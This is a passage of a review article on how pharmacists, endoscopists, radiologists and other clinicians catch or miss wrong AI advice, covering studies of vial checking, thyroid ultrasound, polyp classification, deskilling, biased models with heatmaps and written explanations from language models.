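| Misfilled vials | 292 | 18 | 3 |
| False alarms | 194 | 18 | 19 |
| False approvals | 24 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

If 0.25% of vials were misfilled, the pharmacy would encounter a false approval about every five months. At 1.5%, it would encounter one every three or four weeks, and even at 2.4%, only about every two weeks. The pharmacists in the trial encountered two in a session of about an hour.

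The true number could be smaller, because the model might mistake a misfilled pill for a third product and still reject the vial. It could also be larger, because staff and software may confuse the same look-alikes. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), a later study of when to show advice, found that 93% of the model's mistakes on the study's images were between pills of the same colour and shape.

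Most of the AI errors a pharmacist saw would be false alarms. If 0.25% of vials were misfilled, about six out of seven recommendations to reject a vial would be wrong, while almost every approval would be right. Pharmacists could reasonably learn to doubt the rejections and stop checking the approvals.

When misfills are rarer, the histogram would also lead pharmacists to reject more correct vials for each extra misfill caught. In the trial, the histogram group rejected about two more correct vials than the checkbox group for each extra misfill they caught. If people kept the same error rates, that number would be about 75 in a pharmacy where 1.5% of vials were misfilled, and about 450 where 0.25% were. Rechecking 75 vials to stop one wrong drug may be acceptable, but a busy pharmacist might start to ignore the display if it took 450.

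### Why people miss rare faults

People's error rates would probably change if the targets they were looking for became rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which psychologists reduced the share of pictures that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches of baggage scans and medical images.

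*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one (a change in criterion), but they were not significantly worse at distinguishing targets from other items (*d′*). The analysis found no clear sign that professional searchers were less affected than novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be somewhat exaggerated.

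The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Participants in the Michigan trial got this feedback, but a working pharmacist usually hears about a missed misfill much later, if ever. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect in a pharmacy. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that rarity can even make people more willing to report a target, depending on whether they receive feedback.

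In older vigilance experiments, people watched for brief signals and could miss one by looking away. The photograph a pharmacist checks stays on the screen until they decide, so they have time to look again but may not. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most missed rare targets to lapses of attention. An explanation cannot help during such a lapse unless it regains the person's attention, which a row of four green ticks is unlikely to do if the previous fifty rows looked the same.

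The wording and frequency of AI messages may matter here. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) asked non-experts to search mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer, with help from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. Participants relied too much on the AI in every version, but they missed fewer cancers when it showed a definite message ("Cancer Present") only on suspicious images than when it hedged or showed a message on every image. The Michigan displays put reassuring ticks on most vials and, in one group, added a measure of doubt. The mammogram results suggest testing a plain alert that appears only when the AI finds a mismatch, although the participants were students, not pharmacists.

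Few remedies for the low-prevalence effect have worked. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of seven methods in an earlier series of experiments improved detection. That method, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead scattered known targets through the task and told people afterwards where each one had been. People found more real targets without raising more false alarms. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

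The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. If a pharmacy planted only obvious misfills, such as white capsules in place of blue tablets, its pharmacists would probably not get better at noticing a 40 mg paroxetine tablet in a vial labeled 30 mg. The AI would also have to approve some of the planted misfills, or pharmacists would get no practice at disagreeing with it.

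## AI advice during live ultrasound and colonoscopy

During an ultrasound scan or a colonoscopy, the person who receives the AI's advice also produces the image behind it, unlike in the pharmacy, where a fixed camera photographs every vial in the same way. An ultrasound operator chooses where to place the probe, how hard to press and which frame to freeze. An endoscopist steers a camera through the bowel and decides how closely to inspect a suspicious spot. A wrong output can therefore come from a poor view or from a fault in the model. Both have little time to find out which, because the ultrasound operator may decide on a biopsy within minutes and the endoscopist often decides whether to remove a growth while it is still on the screen.

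### Twenty operators and the same five patients

Thyroid nodules are lumps in a gland at the front of the neck. Most are harmless, so doctors use ultrasound to choose the few that need a biopsy. S-Detect, a program on Samsung's ultrasound machines, analyses a frozen image of a nodule and displays "Possibly benign" or "Possibly malignant".

In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) tested S-Detect at a Copenhagen hospital. Eight medical students and 12 doctors training in ear, nose and throat surgery (three junior, nine senior) each scanned the same five patients, with ten minutes for each. They first classified the nodule under EU-TIRADS, a European system that uses a nodule's appearance and size to decide whether it needs a biopsy. They then froze the frame they thought best, read S-Detect's output and classified the nodule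 again.

S-Detect's diagnoses were right 71.3% of the time on average, but accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% between operators. Edström and colleagues attribute this variation mainly to differences in the images the operators gave it.

| Nodule | Did experts recommend a biopsy? | How often S-Detect was right |
|---|---|---|
| Papillary thyroid cancer | Yes | 15% |
| Benign goitre, patient B | Yes | 90% |
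| Benign cyst | No | 100% |
| Benign follicular adenoma | Yes | 100% |
| Benign goitre, patient E | Yes | 55% |

The program called the only cancer "Possibly malignant" for three of the 20 operators. It called Patient E's harmless nodule benign for 11 operators and malignant for nine, so its result for a single nodule can depend heavily on the frame.

The trial doesn't show that some operators consistently obtain better answers from the AI. With only five patients, one different answer changes the AI's accuracy for an operator by 20 percentage points. If every operator had the same chance of a right answer on each nodule, about one in 14 would still get all five right and about one in 26 would get only two. Among 20 operators, chance alone could easily produce a range of 40% to 100%. The senior doctors scored much higher than the students for scanning skill (4.3 out of 5, against 2.6), but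 the AI was about equally accurate for both groups (72.2% and 74.4%).

The advice did not improve decisions. The accuracy of biopsy recommendations, measured against the experts' view, was 69.8% before the advice and 69.3% after. Operators changed 11 of 90 recommendations, four from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. That difference is too small to show that the advice did harm. Students made seven of the 11 changes and senior doctors made one.

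The operators' task also differed from S-Detect's, because they had to decide whether to biopsy a nodule, while S-Detect assessed whether it was likely to be benign. Ultrasound can only estimate the risk of cancer, so the experts recommended biopsies of four nodules although only one was malignant. An operator who followed a correct "Possibly benign" for the follicular adenoma might have decided against a biopsy that the experts recommended. The trial's figures therefore do not show how often operators caught S-Detect's errors or overrode it needlessly.

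### What S-Detect's reasons could reveal

Besides its diagnosis, S-Detect shows the nodule's measurements and describes features such as its margin, shape and calcium deposits in EU-TIRADS terms. An operator can compare these with the ultrasound image. If S-Detect lists a smooth margin where the operator sees a jagged one, the operator has a specific reason to doubt the diagnosis. The measurements are also worth checking, because S-Detect's widths differed from the experts' by an average of 2.4 mm, compared with 1.7 mm for the operators' own.

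A poor choice of frame is much harder to notice from these reasons. If the frame leaves out the most suspicious part of the nodule, the description may fit the frame even though the diagnosis is wrong. The operator saw the rest of the nodule while moving the probe and might remember what is missing, but a beginner who did not recognise the suspicious part during the scan is unlikely to notice its absence afterwards.

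The cancer in the trial shows how the displayed reasons could mislead even with a reasonable frame. The nodule had a smooth margin, an oval shape and no calcium deposits. The experts put it in the highest risk category because it was markedly darker than the surrounding tissue, but S-Detect does not distinguish markedly dark nodules from mildly dark ones. The program also measured only the nodule's 13 mm width in cross-section, not its 17 mm length. EU-TIRADS recommends a biopsy above 10 mm in the highest category and above 15 mm in the next. An operator who used the displayed width and classed the nodule as mildly dark would therefore have decided against a biopsy.

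Analysing a second frame might be a better check. Edström and colleagues cite two studies of the breast version of S-Detect in which the diagnosis changed between two views of the same lesion in 11.6% and 18.1% of cases. An operator who saw such a change would know that the answer depends on the view, without having to understand the model's reasons. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) recommends automatic checks of image quality and models that withhold an answer when the image is unsuitable.

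All the operators in Copenhagen saw the descriptions and measurements together with the diagnosis. The trial therefore tested S-Detect's advice as a whole, and cannot show whether the descriptions and measurements made that advice better or worse.

### Accepting and rejecting polyp labels

In colonoscopy, detection software marks possible polyps (growths on the bowel lining) as the endoscopist withdraws the camera, and classification software labels the type of a polyp the endoscopist has already found. The type matters because adenomas, a common type of polyp, can turn into cancer, while small hyperplastic polyps are usually harmless. An endoscopist who could reliably tell them apart could leave some polyps in place and avoid laboratory tests on others.

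Dubois, Jalal and colleagues (2026), in *Human-machine interaction in optical polyp diagnosis*, analysed 754 polyps smaller than 10 mm from colonoscopies between 2022 and 2025. AI software labelled each polyp neoplastic (a group that includes adenomas) or hyperplastic. Before removing the polyp, the endoscopist either accepted the label or gave a different diagnosis, and a laboratory later established the true type.

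The neoplastic labels that endoscopists accepted were correct 89.1% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the hyperplastic labels they accepted. Nearly a third of the polyps that both the AI and the endoscopist called hyperplastic were therefore something else, and an endoscopist who acted on the label could have left them in the bowel.

These percentages cover only the labels that endoscopists accepted, so they do not show how often endoscopists caught the AI's errors. The published abstract gives no overall override rate. Suppose endoscopists accepted 100 hyperplastic labels, of which 31 were wrong. If they had also rejected 10 wrong labels, they would have caught 10 of 41 errors, or 24%, and if they had rejected 60, they would have caught 60 of 91, or 66%. In both cases, 69% of the accepted labels would be correct.

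Some of the rejections were mistakes. Among the correct labels they rejected, endoscopists changed 23.4% of the neoplastic ones and 29.5% of the hyperplastic ones to "sessile serrated lesion", a flat type of polyp that can also become cancerous. The software has no separate label for this type, so an endoscopist who suspects it gets little help. Dubois and colleagues consider it clinically safe to call hyperplastic polyps serrated lesions, but note that doing so may lead to extra colonoscopies.

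A larger study from the same Montreal hospital, *Computer-assisted versus unassisted optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (Oleksiw, Medawar and colleagues, 2026), compared 1,827 polyps of 5 mm or less that endoscopists diagnosed with or without AI. The AI's own labels identified 76.1% of adenomas, and endoscopists who used the AI identified 85.6%. If the two sets of polyps were similar, the AI missed 239 of every 1,000 adenomas and the endoscopists missed 144, so the endoscopists must have corrected at least 95 of the AI's 239 misses, or 40%.

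They probably did this from their own knowledge, since endoscopists without AI identified 83.8% of adenomas, not significantly different from the result with AI. The comparison was not randomised, because AI use depended on the room and the endoscopist's choice. But its result is consistent with a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, which concludes that live studies have not shown that classification software significantly improves endoscopists' diagnoses.

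### What the screen shows besides the label

According to the *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening*, three commercial classifiers, CAD EYE, GI Genius and EndoBRAIN, can only label a polyp as neoplastic or non-neoplastic. They give no reason that the endoscopist could check, but the endoscopist can compare the label with the polyp's surface. In *Real life implementation of an AI based optical diagnosis*, for example, endoscopists use CAD EYE with blue light that makes surface features easier to see.

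Some systems can also return "no prediction", which at least prompts the endoscopist to clean the lens or try another angle. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports that "no prediction" results were common, with no evidence that they depended on the endoscopist's experience.

The live results from Montreal therefore concern advice without explanations. The closest test of added information used recorded polyps and added an uncertainty display. In *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2024), 23 endoscopists diagnosed 60 polyps, first alone and then with the AI's prediction, shown either by itself or with a confidence score. Their accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6%. They initially disagreed with the AI 501 times and followed it in 183 of those cases. In 244 of the disagreements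 (48.7%), they chose correctly between their own diagnosis and the AI's.

These figures allow a rough estimate of both rates. If every endoscopist diagnosed all 60 polyps and changed a diagnosis only to follow the AI, the rise in accuracy equals about 101 extra correct diagnoses. On those assumptions, the endoscopists followed correct advice about 142 times and wrong advice about 41 times, and the AI was right in about 358 of the disagreements and wrong in about 143. The endoscopists therefore rejected about 71% of the wrong advice and 60% of the correct advice, which is only slightly better than chance at distinguishing the two. Accuracy rose because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

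Showing endoscopists the confidence score made them less likely to follow the AI unless the score was above 60. The scale may partly explain this. It ran from 0 for benign to 100 for premalignant or malignant, so a score of 5 meant near certainty that the polyp was benign, but a hurried reader could mistake it for very low confidence. Endoscopists may also have wanted stronger evidence before calling a polyp harmless. The abstract does not report separately how often people with and without the score rejected wrong predictions, so it is unclear whether the score helped them catch errors.

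### Added time and false alerts

Detection software adds little time on average. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, reports an increase of nine seconds per withdrawal, which it describes as clinically unimportant. The review describes a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps as a greater concern because it exposes patients to unnecessary procedures. In an international survey, *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, 49% of endoscopists felt that detection software made procedures longer, but over 80% would use it when available.

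False alerts may be more of a burden than the average delay suggests. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, cite studies that counted 26 or 27 false alerts per colonoscopy, most of them brief marks on normal lining or bowel contents. They interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert, mid-career endoscopists learned to ignore false ones, and most late-career endoscopists stopped using the software because they found the alerts distracting and of little benefit. Thirteen interviews can't establish how common these habits are, but endoscopists who ignore most alerts may dismiss a correct one, and those who stop using the software lose the correct alerts too.

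Adding an explanation to each alert could make this worse. If each explanation took two seconds to read, 27 false alerts would add 54 seconds to a withdrawal that typically lasts nine or ten minutes, and the endoscopist would spend that time reading about normal tissue instead of looking at the bowel.

### Unaided detection after routine AI use

Users need their own skill to notice when advice is wrong, and routine use of AI might weaken it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced detection software, the examination date determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with colonoscopies done without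 AI in the three months after. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma (the adenoma detection rate) fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when detection software was on. The reduction remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

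However, the number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382, so endoscopists may have been more rushed or tired, as Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted in expert comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no data on how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

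Detection with AI switched on was 25.3% in the later period, also below the earlier unaided rate, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. A loss of skill could have done the same if the software only partly made up for it. The study can't separate these explanations. The fall was also largest at centres that started with high rates, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good three months.

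*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill from using detection software. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
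|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The rise with AI was significant only in the inexperienced group. For experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times those before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, so the trial is evidence against a lasting loss of that size, but not against a smaller one. The trial counted only larger polyps, so it could have missed a decline in finding tiny ones.

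The two results could both be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided detection, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. A three-year study of 53 endoscopists, which the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises, makes this less certain. The endoscopists used AI in some colonoscopies and not in others, but unaided detection kept improving among those with high initial rates and did not change significantly among the rest. However, ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

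Budzyń and colleagues name explainable AI as a possible remedy, along with techniques that make doctors think before they see the advice. In a published reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call for regular practice with the AI off and for displays that show uncertainty and the visual basis of each alert. None of these studies compared endoscopists who had used AI with explanations to those who had used it without them. Explanations might teach a trainee what to look for, but when the software misses a polyp, it produces no alert to explain, so the patient depends on the endoscopist's own search.

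## Medical diagnosis with wrong or biased AI advice

The live colonoscopy studies tested labels without reasons, so they could not show whether a reason would have exposed a wrong label. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by giving clinicians advice from deliberately faulty models, along with heatmaps that showed the faults.

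### Biased models and visible faults

In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot meet the body's needs. They saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then assessed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways, separately as possible causes.

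After two patients without AI, the clinicians assessed six patients with an AI score from 0 to 100 for each disease. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the scores alone and 226 to see them with explanations. For three of the six patients, one of the three scores came from a biased model. Syfrah reproduces the registry entry, which describes three biases, one for each disease:

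- The pneumonia model gave a high score to every patient aged 80 or over.
- The heart failure model gave a high score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- The COPD model gave a high score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

Each clinician saw only one of these biases. In the explanation group, a Grad-CAM heatmap appeared over the X-ray whenever a score was above 50. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team had trained the "pneumonia" model to predict age. Its heatmap highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age, although pneumonia affects the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought such faults were obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them.

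| Information shown | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, which was not a significant improvement. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps might have reversed nearly two-thirds of the loss or made it worse. They also came with a gain of 1.5 points when the model was sound. If clinicians had been using the heatmaps to detect faults, the gain should have been much larger with the biased models than with the sound ones.

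Accuracy on the disease with the biased score probably fell by more than 11.3 points. The registry entry defines accuracy over all three judgements about a patient, but only one of the three scores was biased. If the published figures follow that definition, and accuracy on the other two diseases did not change, accuracy on the third fell by about 34 points.

The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have, as would be expected if they followed models that overstated the risk. Accuracy is still not quite the same as the error-catching rate, because a biased score can be right by luck, as when a patient over 80 does have pneumonia.

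### Why showing the fault did not help

Jabbour suggests that clinicians have to understand both what a heatmap is meant to convey and what a particular one shows. A heatmap shows where the model found something, but not what it found. A clinician who saw coloured collarbones had to know that the colour marked what had raised the score, guess that the model was responding to bone density, and connect bone density with age. The COPD bias was probably even harder to recognise, since a filter changes the whole X-ray and may leave no single spot to notice. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues had found the same weakness with planted cues such as a blurred background.

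Even a clinician who worked out the model's reason might have accepted it, because pneumonia is more common in old people and obesity raises the risk of heart failure. The model's fault was giving a high score to everyone in the group, which is hard to see from one patient.

Clinicians also had few chances to spot a pattern. They could see up to 18 heatmaps across six patients and three diseases, and at most three of these came from a biased score. They did not know that the researchers had tampered with any of the models, so they could easily have dismissed an odd heatmap as a technical glitch.

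An AI can reach a correct diagnosis for a bad reason, so a clinician who distrusted the heatmap still had to decide whether the patient had pneumonia. Clinicians working without AI were wrong on about a quarter of such judgements. Some of those shown the heatmap may have noticed the fault in the AI's reasoning but kept its diagnosis because the patient's other findings seemed to fit.

The accuracy figures cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers could do so by asking clinicians, before they give a diagnosis, what the heatmap marked and whether that was a good reason for the AI's advice. Radiologists might also have done better than the participants, who were clinicians who treat patients and do not specialise in reading images. The participants were also younger than average, and a web survey leaves out much of what a clinician learns at the bedside.

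### Experienced readers and wrong suggestions

Radiologists are also vulnerable to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

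| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column implies a needless override rate of 18–20% in all three groups, so experience made little difference to how often radiologists kept correct advice. The most experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many errors as the least experienced, but they still rated more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms incorrectly. The last column gives a minimum for the error-catching rate, because a radiologist could reject the suggested category and choose another wrong one.

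These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, without a no-advice baseline, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. This can lead to unnecessary further tests for patients.

Whereas Dratsch and colleagues varied the suggestions, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) varied the explanations and kept the advice correct in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They showed chest X-rays to 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with written findings and a proposed diagnosis, and half also had arrows pointing to the abnormality. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others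 that it came from a radiologist.

The arrows made the internal medicine and emergency doctors 5.7 percentage points more accurate. The radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant, perhaps because most were already right. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows seemed to help radiologists a lot.

The advice was always correct, so "accuracy" here means agreement with it, and the arrows made participants less likely to override it wrongly. The experiment did not measure how often doctors catch wrong advice. In an earlier study with the same X-rays but no arrows, doctors often failed to dismiss wrong advice, and Gaube and colleagues expect that these participants would have failed too. An arrow beside a wrong diagnosis could help a doctor notice that the lung looks normal there, or it could persuade them that they see something. The arrows also came from a senior radiologist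 who knew the right answer, so they were much better explanations than a model's heatmap would usually be.

### Written explanations

When a language model gives its reasons in writing, the user doesn't have to interpret colours or arrows. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that most research on doctors and language models had assessed whether the diagnoses were correct and neglected the influence of the explanations.

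*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared written explanations with other kinds in two experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse pictures.

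The table shows how much the lay participants' accuracy changed with AI, in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every type of explanation increased agreement with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong, and written explanations increased it most. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was lower with written explanations than with confidence alone, and the difference was just statistically significant (*p* = 0.035). Because there were only two possible answers, accuracy in these cases was also the rate at which participants caught the AI's errors.

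Written explanations still produced the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Compared with showing only the AI's confidence, they would add 24 correct decisions where the AI was right and about 6.5 missed errors where it was wrong, in 600 decisions with the same mix of advice. They would do more harm than good if a missed error were at least 3.7 times as bad as a needless override, which is plausible when the error is calling a melanoma harmless. If the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time, written explanations would also lower overall accuracy.

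The explanations were persuasive partly because they were often true in a narrow sense. GPT-4V rarely cited signs that were absent from the picture, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or unclear. In one case, it mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and its explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves. Such asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a lay person has no way of knowing how asymmetric a harmless mole can be.

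These explanations also could not have faithfully described how the prediction was made, because a separate image model had classified the mole and GPT-4V then wrote reasons to fit the result. The similar images were also flawed, because they all carried the label the AI had predicted. Someone who saw three melanomas resembling the photograph did not see the harmless moles that might have resembled it just as closely.

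Lay participants were also poor judges of the explanations' quality. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and when the AI was right, even the low-rated ones raised accuracy more than low-rated heatmaps or similar images did. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

### Whether doctors resist written explanations

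The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed in their three most likely diagnoses. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction and confidence alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and a written explanation raised it by 17.7. This difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation.

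Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to wrong advice. In Zewe's article, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. That is plausible, but the experiment was a weak test of it. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions and, if those cases were as hard as the rest, would have got only about 0.3 of them right working alone, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. Accuracy would also stay the same if a physician replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis. To measure overreliance, the researchers would have to count how often physicians entered the AI's wrong answer.

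The same problem affects the study's measure of deference. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. But a physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each case right would misdiagnose both of two wrongly advised cases 78% of the time, and would usually count as deferential. This may also help explain why deferential participants had performed worse before they saw any advice.

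A more informative comparison is with 320 medical students on the same task, who relied more on the AI than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This fits the pattern among radiologists, where experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not remove it. But more physicians met the definition of deferential when they saw the AI's written explanation before making their own diagnosis.

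Written explanations had one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08), even when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can ask a colleague or order a test. By contrast, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports only that explanations made dermatologists more confident, which doesn't help when their diagnosis is wrong.

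In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) would actively discourage asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. They argue that text in the form of human reasoning makes people treat a model as an expert to defer to. They also discuss chain of thought, the text that many language models generate before their final answer. It can make answers more accurate, but it may not describe how the model reached them, and users often see only a summary. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental. The lay participants' results support it, but the physicians' better-matched confidence suggests that trained users would be worse off without written reasons.

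Physicians can also underuse a good model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Making physicians more sceptical of everything a model writes would not close the gap between their scores and the model's.

### Training in AI

Training may not be enough to stop clinicians from misreading explanations or trusting them too readily. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice from a model still misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. Sánchez classes evidence of this kind as a signal that needs confirmation, because it comes from single or limited studies.

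Training did not remove automation bias in this study, which is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion from older work on automation. It may still have reduced the bias, but to measure that effect, researchers would have to give the same wrong advice to similar physicians without training.

The content of the training probably matters too. General warnings that AI makes mistakes may only make doctors more willing to reject any advice, good or bad. Practice in recognising particular faults, such as a pneumonia heatmap centred on bone, might help them tell good advice from bad. Jabbour's participants would be a good group to test this on, since many of them seem not to have used the evidence they were shown.

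### Can an explanation validate a single decision?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on both the dermatology and the annotated X-ray studies, argued with colleagues in 2021 that current explanations cannot validate an individual decision.

1. The explanation may be unfaithful. Lack and colleagues write that nobody has conclusively shown that explanations produced after the fact reliably reveal how a model reached a particular output.
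2. A faithful explanation is incomplete. A heatmap over the lower lung does not say whether the model responded to an infection or to a flaw in the image, and a doctor is likely to assume the reason that they would have had themselves.
3. A good reason can accompany a wrong answer, as the asymmetrical but harmless mole did.

On this view, the evidence for trusting a system has to come from testing it on many patients. Jabbour also told The Hospitalist that researchers should check models carefully for bias before hospitals use them.

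In 2020, Amann and colleagues argued that explanations help to resolve disagreements between a clinician and an AI, whichever of the two is mistaken. They expected this to work mostly for systematic errors, which affect a whole group of patients, and much less for random ones.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023) describes a well-known pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. In the hospital records, patients with asthma had done better because doctors had sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent those patients home. Anyone with some knowledge of the lungs who saw "asthma: lower risk" would object. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) gives another example, a model that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that an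 intensive care patient would soon die.

Jabbour's experiment is a hard test for Amann and colleagues' position because the AI's errors were systematic and the heatmaps displayed them. Heatmaps should have been most likely to help under these conditions, but they did not help significantly. One difference from the asthma model is that clinicians had to infer the faulty reason from a coloured collarbone instead of reading it in a label such as "asthma: lower risk". A bar chart that attributed the pneumonia score almost entirely to age might have helped more, but the experiment did not include one.

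Clinicians may also have seldom disagreed with the AI. An explanation can settle a disagreement only if the clinician already doubts the advice, and a high pneumonia score for an 80-year-old who is struggling to breathe is not surprising. Gaube's arrows did seem to settle disagreements, but only in the AI's favour, since the AI was never wrong. In the dermatology experiment, lay people also moved towards the AI when their own answer had been right and the AI's was wrong. So far, explanations have been better at persuading people to accept correct advice than at helping them reject wrong advice.

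The results do not fully support Ghassemi and colleagues either. The coloured bones were evidence against the pneumonia score, and a clinician who understood them would have had good grounds to disregard it. An absurd explanation can therefore discredit a single decision, even if no explanation can validate one. A sensible explanation is only weak reassurance, but the lay participants treated it as proof.

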